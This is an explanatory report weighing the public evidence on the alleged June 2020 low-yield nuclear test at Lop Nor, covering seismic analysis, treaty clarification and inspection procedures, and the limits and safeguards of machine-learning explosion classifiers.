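- The program needed enough evidence from the stations that usually record events in each area. A signal that only Makanchi recorded would probably not have qualified.
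- At regional distances, a template works only for events within several kilometres of its own source. If each template covered a generous 10 km in every direction, all 76 together would cover about 4% of the area searched. More distant stations allow larger gaps, but they are less likely to record such a weak event.

All the templates came from after 2003, so none was a known nuclear test. Liang cites a 2020 report in which two experts at Lawrence Livermore wrote that templates from past tests might let the IMS find new explosions of a few tons at the same sites. Such templates would suit this case better, although they might not match an explosion in a cavity well.

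### What satellites and air samples added

Rodgers and Bermudez, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, saw no significant change between satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second three days after the alleged test. They warn that the site is large, that a test could have taken place elsewhere, and that a test in this tunnel might not have left visible traces.

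The images are therefore weak evidence against the accusation. Suppose a test in this area had a 40% chance of leaving a visible change, and an analyst had a 5% chance of seeing such a change without a test. Seeing no change would then lower the odds of a test there by a little over a third (0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63). It would hardly affect the odds of a test elsewhere on the site.

Osugi points out that by March nobody had announced a detection of radioactive particles or gas. This could be evidence against a decoupled test, because the National Research Council thought such tests much more likely to leak than ordinary ones. But the public doesn't know whether any aircraft sampled the air nearby, or how much gas from such a small explosion would have reached the nearest station. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence than a published search that found no radioactive material.

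### The case that China tested

The best argument for the US position combines the seismic signal with other evidence. If the US government expected low-yield testing at Lop Nor and had independent reasons to suspect this date, it would need much less seismic evidence than an outside seismologist would to conclude that a test took place. A weak signal with strong P waves from roughly the right direction is about what it should expect from such a test.

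Some public evidence supports that expectation. In 2019 the State Department wrote that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before. Satellite images show new tunnels, roads and drilling at the site. China has a reason to want more data, as it has carried out only 45 known tests and the United States more than 1,000. According to UNITED24 Media, The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that US intelligence agencies believe there was a series of very small tests.

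China is also partly responsible for the shortage of seismic evidence. Yeaw said that during talks China had refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nor as those the United States accepts near its Nevada site. SWP considers China's blanket denials unconvincing and thinks its lack of openness strengthens the suspicion.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics can object that Washington's public claim is stronger than its public evidence, even if it also has secret intelligence. No independent analysis appears to have confirmed an explosion, let alone a nuclear one. China could be preparing the new tunnels for tests, but it could also use them for experiments that the treaty permits. The United States has similar facilities in Nevada.

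Decoupling also makes the accusation hard to disprove, because it can explain both a weak signal and the absence of a clear detection by the IMS. An ordinary small earthquake explains both as well, so only evidence that a harmless event would be unlikely to produce can support the hypothesis. So far, the P/S ratio at one station is the only publicly described measurement that comes close to being such evidence.

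The signal's value as evidence depends heavily on how the US analysts found it, which the public record doesn't show. If intelligence pointed to 22 June first and they then found a signal at the right time, the match is meaningful. If they searched years of recordings for the most explosion-like tremor near Lop Nor, they were bound to find something. Kitov's program listed about ten events a day in the wider region. If 10% of them had an explosion-like ratio at a single station, as in the American earthquake data, there would be about one a day. Some of Kitov's events may be false or too weak to measure, and many may be mine blasts, but even a tenth of that rate would give more than 30 candidates a year.

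The public evidence best supports NORSAR's conclusion that both an explosion and an earthquake are serious possibilities. Calling the event a nuclear test requires information that the United States has not released.

### Did AI bring the event back?

The accusation came almost six years after the signal. Dengler, an emeritus professor of geology at Cal Poly Humboldt in California, discussed the delay in a newspaper column four days after Yeaw's first speech. Dengler wrote that machine learning had become much better at separating explosions from earthquakes, and guessed that AI was one reason for the renewed interest.

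There seems to be no public evidence for this, and the column gives none. Yeaw described comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, which either a classifier or an analyst with a chart of P/S ratios could make. NORSAR also cited the P/S ratio, and Kitov used template matching. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest instead that US experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts interpret older data. That is also speculation, though the experiments were intended to help recognise small, concealed tests. New intelligence or a political decision to publish an old assessment could explain the delay equally well.

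### What a classifier could have added

Most of the published models were not built for a signal like the Makanchi recording. Arora and Le Bras trained their network on recordings from stations more than 2,000 km away, and its accuracy was already much lower between magnitudes 3 and 3.5. The models of Kong and colleagues were trained on explosions as small as this event, but only with recordings from stations within 250 km. The filter that Barama and Williams used to remove weak signals might discard the recording before it reaches the network.

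The closest fit is the regional model by Barama and Kong, which covers distances of roughly 550 to 2,200 km and was about 90% accurate on equal numbers of earthquake and nuclear recordings. If it makes both kinds of error equally often, the answer "explosion" multiplies the odds by nine. The table combines this with the factor of 6.5 from the P/S ratio:

| Probability of an explosion beforehand | After a P/S ratio above 1 | If the classifier also answers "explosion" and its errors are independent |
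| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6% | 37% |
| 10% | 42% | 87% |
| 50% | 87% | 98% |

The last column is too optimistic. The classifier would use the same recording as the P/S ratio, so anything that distorted one could distort the other. Its 90% figure also comes from nuclear tests that were mostly much larger and almost all coupled. On a faint signal from a possible cavity, its answer might shift the odds by much less than a factor of nine, and this can't be checked because there are no recordings of known decoupled tests at Lop Nor. Even if the figures were right, two analysts who started at 1% and 50% would still disagree after seeing the same result. An answer of "explosion" also wouldn't show that the event was nuclear, because a 10-tonne chemical explosion could produce the same answer.

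Machine learning could help more with the harmless events. A detector trained on small earthquakes could search years of Makanchi recordings and compile a much fuller list of tremors and mine blasts around Lop Nor. Analysts would need to check the list and set aside anything suspicious before measuring how often a harmless event of about magnitude 2.75 looks as much like an explosion as the June signal did. A rate of one in 200 would make Yeaw's comparison meaningful evidence of an explosion, while a rate of one in ten would make the signal unremarkable. Such a study could use the station's existing recordings of ordinary earthquakes and blasts, without any recordings of secret tests.

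## What stops a wrong result from becoming an accusation?

No rule stops a government from accusing another state before anyone has checked a suspicious result. The treaty gives governments ways to settle their doubts, but only once it enters into force. Until then, protection against a false accusation depends on analysts, other kinds of sensor and cautious officials. Developers can also build safeguards into the models, though researchers have tested few of these on real monitoring data.

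Suppose that a neural network gives a small earthquake a score of 0.95 for "explosion". These checks could still expose the mistake:

| Check | Who carries it out | Available now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst review | The IDC and national data centres | Yes |
| Comparison with other sensor types | The IDC and national data centres | Yes, but radioactive gas can take weeks to arrive |
| Atmospheric transport modelling | The IDC and national data centres | Yes |
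| Formal clarification | Governments and the CTBTO | Only after entry into force |
| On-site inspection | CTBTO inspectors | Only after entry into force |

### Checks that work today

An IDC analyst would check that the signals belong to one event and correct its location. A corrected depth of 40 km would rule out a nuclear test, but if the earthquake was shallow, the review might not reveal the neural network's mistake. The IDC doesn't appear to use neural networks to label events as explosions, so the score would more likely come from a national data centre or a university, where the checks depend on local practice.

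National data centres analyse IMS data for their governments, and some can add recordings from domestic stations or satellite images. Their abilities vary a great deal, and a government without practised analysts may have to rely on another country's interpretation of a signal. In December 2025, 14 analysts from 14 countries practised on invented cases in Vienna, using isotope ratios to work out what had released a radioactive sample and when. The CTBTO described it as the first advanced in-person course of its kind, and a British participant said that many of the analysts wanted better access to training.

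Radioactive gas would be the most useful independent evidence, but analysts have to know where it came from. In atmospheric transport modelling, software uses weather records to follow the air backwards from a station. For each place and time, it calculates how much a release would have thinned out on the way. Analysts can then estimate the size of the release:

release = measured concentration / dilution factor

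Suppose a station measures 0.001 becquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre, and the dilution factor for the earthquake's location is 10⁻¹⁶ per cubic metre. A release there would have to be 10¹³ becquerels to explain the measurement, about what a one-kiloton test might leak. But if the factor for a medical isotope plant nearer the station is 10⁻¹⁵, a release of 10¹² becquerels would explain the same measurement, and such a plant releases that much on an ordinary day. The calculation is more decisive when the air over the earthquake never reached the station, because the xenon must then have come from somewhere else.

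### Asking the other government

Once the treaty is in force, a government with doubts should first try to clear them up by asking. The treaty text, in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), offers three formal routes:

- It can ask the other state directly, which must answer within 48 hours. Neither has to tell anyone else.
- It can ask the head of the CTBTO for any relevant information that the organisation holds. This can also stay private.
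- It can ask the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, to obtain an answer. This takes up to 96 hours, and the Council must inform all other member states of the request and the reply.

The route a government chooses could therefore determine whether the mislabelled earthquake leads to a private exchange or to a dispute that every member state knows about. A government that is not satisfied with the Council's answers can ask for a meeting, where the Council may recommend measures against the other state.

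According to *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024), negotiators and officials have paid much less attention to clarification than to monitoring stations or inspections. After looking at disputes under the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, Chalmers and Wingo concluded that formal requests create "a very public stage", which states could misuse. They think governments can build confidence more easily in private, and suggest starting with voluntary declarations about test sites and visits to them.

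A government may be unable to share evidence from secret sources, and others may not trust it if it does. A classifier would raise a similar problem, because a score of 0.95 means little to a government that can't run the model on the same recordings and see how often it is wrong.

Notice of large explosions could prevent some false alarms. Under the treaty's confidence-building measures, as Osugi notes, a state could report chemical explosions above 300 tonnes of TNT. That would cover the largest mine blasts, but not a single charge like the 16-ton one in Nevada in 2023, which looks more like a small nuclear test than a mine blast does.

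### Sending inspectors

A state can also request an on-site inspection, with or without asking for clarification first. The request must be based on IMS data, technical information from national sources, or both. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. Approval requires 30 of the 51 members to vote in favour, so 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it or not voting.

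If the Council approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They can stay for 60 days, and for up to 70 more if a majority of the Council agrees. Drilling also needs a majority. The inspected state may restrict access to protect military secrets, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. If the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations or suspend its right to ask for inspections. These penalties discourage accusations made in bad faith but don't prevent honest mistakes.

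The deadlines are short partly because the evidence disappears. About 45% of an explosion's xenon-133 is left after six days, but only 0.03% after 60. However, xenon can take weeks to reach a station, as it did after North Korea's 2013 test, so the Council might have to vote on seismic evidence alone. A government that waited for the xenon would have stronger evidence for its request, but inspectors would find less when they arrived.

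According to Chalmers and Wingo, an inspection would very probably find evidence of a nuclear explosion larger than about 100 tons. Below that size, finding nothing would not clear the accused state. The signal of June 2020 corresponds to an explosion of only 3 to 15 tonnes, unless a cavity muffled it.

### The 2026 exercise in Namibia

The CTBTO can't carry out inspections yet, but it can rehearse them. Its third full-scale exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia's Erongo Region, after exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. According to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), the organisation shipped and flew in about 150 tonnes of equipment and set up a base in Swakopmund. Hartman (2026) reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* that the exercise cost 150 million Namibian dollars and had a search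 area of about 900 square kilometres.

The roughly 250 participants came from more than 60 countries, including Russia. Floyd told Kommersant that one group played the inspectors, while others played the inspected state and the countries that had requested the inspection. The organisers planted physical evidence for the inspectors to find but used no nuclear material. The exercise was meant to test equipment and procedures and to judge the organisation's readiness. The CTBTO had apparently not published an evaluation by early December, so it is too soon to say how well the teams did.

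*On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*, by Summers and Bramnik, describes plans for a search area close to the treaty's limit of 1,000 square kilometres. A circle of that size has a radius of about 18 km. If seismologists misplace an event by more than that, inspectors may search the wrong place. A location estimated from a faint signal at a single station could easily be that far off.

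### What the US workshop asked of AI

Developers can try to make wrong results rarer, or at least easier to spot. In February 2021 the NNSA held an online workshop for more than 250 people on AI for detecting nuclear weapons programmes, a wider task than monitoring tests. Borders and colleagues wrote that such systems must find faint signals in noisy data, learn from very few examples, and behave predictably in conditions that differ from their training.

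The speakers did not all agree on how to balance false alarms against missed tests. Angie Sheffield, who managed the NNSA's research programme on AI, said that decisions on diplomacy or military action leave "little tolerance for false positives". Emma Hague, a chief data scientist in the Energy Department's intelligence office, said that analysts usually prefer a model that misses as little as possible, even though it raises more false alarms. An agency can satisfy both by setting a lower threshold for reviewing an event than for making an accusation.

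The panel also reported that decision makers rarely object to uncertain results. But a model's stated uncertainty helps only if people pass it on, and in 1997 the CIA's alert about the Kara Sea left out the uncertainty that its own specialists had expressed.

### Calibrated scores

If a model's scores are calibrated, about 90% of the events it scores at 0.9 are explosions. Developers can use labelled examples to adjust the scores until this is roughly true, but the adjustment may not hold for unfamiliar signals.

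*Uncertainty estimation via ensembles of deep learning models and dropout layers* (Messuti, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly confidence can mislead. The team trained 56 networks to tell whether the first motion in an earthquake recording was up or down. The networks were more than 97% accurate on recordings with a clear answer, and the team then tested them on about 923,000 that analysts had called undecidable.

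Averaging the networks' scores produced more intermediate scores, which indicate doubt, than a single network did, as the team intended. But many averages were still close to 0 or 1. The researchers could confirm only 140 of 400 recordings scored as almost certainly moving upwards, and 90 of 400 scored as almost certainly moving downwards. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, since some recordings may have been impossible to judge, but nothing justified scores so close to certainty.

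These were general earthquake data, and no published study seems to have checked whether an explosion classifier's scores are calibrated on IMS data. Parts of that check may be impossible. If a calibrated model gives events a 0.1% chance of being nuclear tests, about one in 1,000 of them should be a test, but there have been far too few recent tests to check this.

### Refusing to answer

A model could also abstain by labelling an unfamiliar signal "unknown" instead of choosing a class. This would have helped the networks of Kharita and colleagues, which classified landslides and avalanches as explosions. The difficulty is recognising unfamiliar signals. The networks in the first-motion study often assigned high confidence to recordings they should have labelled "unknown".

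Monitoring research offers only a little evidence. Flagging unusual gamma-ray spectra from IMS stations looks useful, but the one-class models for xenon did little better than guessing on simulated data. Letting a seismic explosion classifier abstain still seems to be only a proposal for the IMS.

Researchers have also tried to repair unfamiliar inputs instead of rejecting them. In one experiment presented at the workshop, software cleaned up blurred photographs before a network classified them. This raised the network's accuracy from 7.2% to 46.4%, but it still misclassified more than half of the photographs.

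How analysts handle the "unknown" events matters as much as how the model picks them. If the model abstained on 10% of the roughly 25,700 real events a year, analysts would have about seven a day to examine. A muffled test might well be among them, because it would look unlike the tests in the archives. Abstention would then work as intended, as long as nobody ignored an event for being "unknown".

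### Explanations that an analyst can check

Explaining results to analysts is the safeguard with the best support from real IMS data. Cohen and colleagues tested their filter for phantom events on such data, and analysts can see why an event scored badly. They modelled only real events, because they could use physics to predict which stations should record one, while phantom events arise in too many different ways to model.

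With both models set to keep 95% of real events, the explainable model would leave about 4,500 more false events a year than the most accurate one, or 12 more a day. That seems a modest drawback for decisions that people can check.

However, the filter explains only why an event is probably real, not why it is probably a bomb. For explosion classifiers, the closest equivalent is a heat map like the one Kong and colleagues used. Nobody appears to have measured whether either kind of explanation helps monitoring analysts catch a model's mistakes. A plausible explanation could even make a wrong answer more convincing.

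### Leaving out whole sites

An agency can learn where not to rely on a model by testing it on a site absent from its training data, although this can't correct an individual error. Researchers have tested models this way with North Korea's nuclear tests and with chemical explosions in four American regions. They don't seem to have done so for every major nuclear test site, although the recordings exist.

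In one example from the workshop, Garrison Flynn's team at Los Alamos used sensors around a research reactor to estimate its power level, but had data from only five periods when the reactor ran at partial power. Recordings from the same period closely resembled each other, so the team trained its model on four periods and tested it on the fifth. But all five periods came from one reactor, so the test couldn't show whether the model would work at another.

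### How much a human reviewer helps

The workshop's panel said officials would never base a decision solely on an algorithm's output. It also expected automation to range from minimal to full, depending on the task. Both can be true, because a person may make the final decision after software has removed events from the list. IDC analysts do search for events the software missed, but they can't search everything with equal care.

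Analysts may also accept a machine's score without checking it properly. Researchers have found this tendency, called automation bias, among pilots and doctors, but no public experiment seems to have measured it among people who look for nuclear tests.

A simple calculation shows what it could cost. Suppose that a model labels 5% of tests as harmless and that an analyst working alone would miss 10%. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.5% of tests get past both. If the analyst accepts the model's answer unchecked half the time, the share rises to

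0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 2.75%

which is more than five times as high. An agency could reduce the problem by hiding the score until the analyst has recorded a judgement. It could also slip recordings of known explosions into the daily work to see how often analysts follow a wrong score.

Time pressure probably makes deference worse. The automatic list has grown slowly, from an average of about 58,000 events a year over the decade that Cohen and colleagues studied to nearly 62,000 in the final year. If five analysts each spent seven hours a day on review, they would have about 12 minutes per event on a typical day, but only about two on a day with 1,000 events. More sensitive detectors, such as Kitov's template search around Lop Nor, could add many more events to the list.

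Automation can also relieve this pressure. The best filter that Cohen and colleagues tested would remove about 25,800 phantoms a year. If an analyst needs five minutes to reject each one, the filter would free 2,150 hours for difficult events, more than a year's work for one person. NET-VISA already finds real events that the older software missed, and analysts miss some too. People are not always more careful than the rest of the system, as the false alarm over the Kara Sea showed.

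Automation is easiest to justify when software only adds events to the list or reorders it. If the software removes a real test from the list, no analyst will see it unless someone has a reason to go back to the original recordings.
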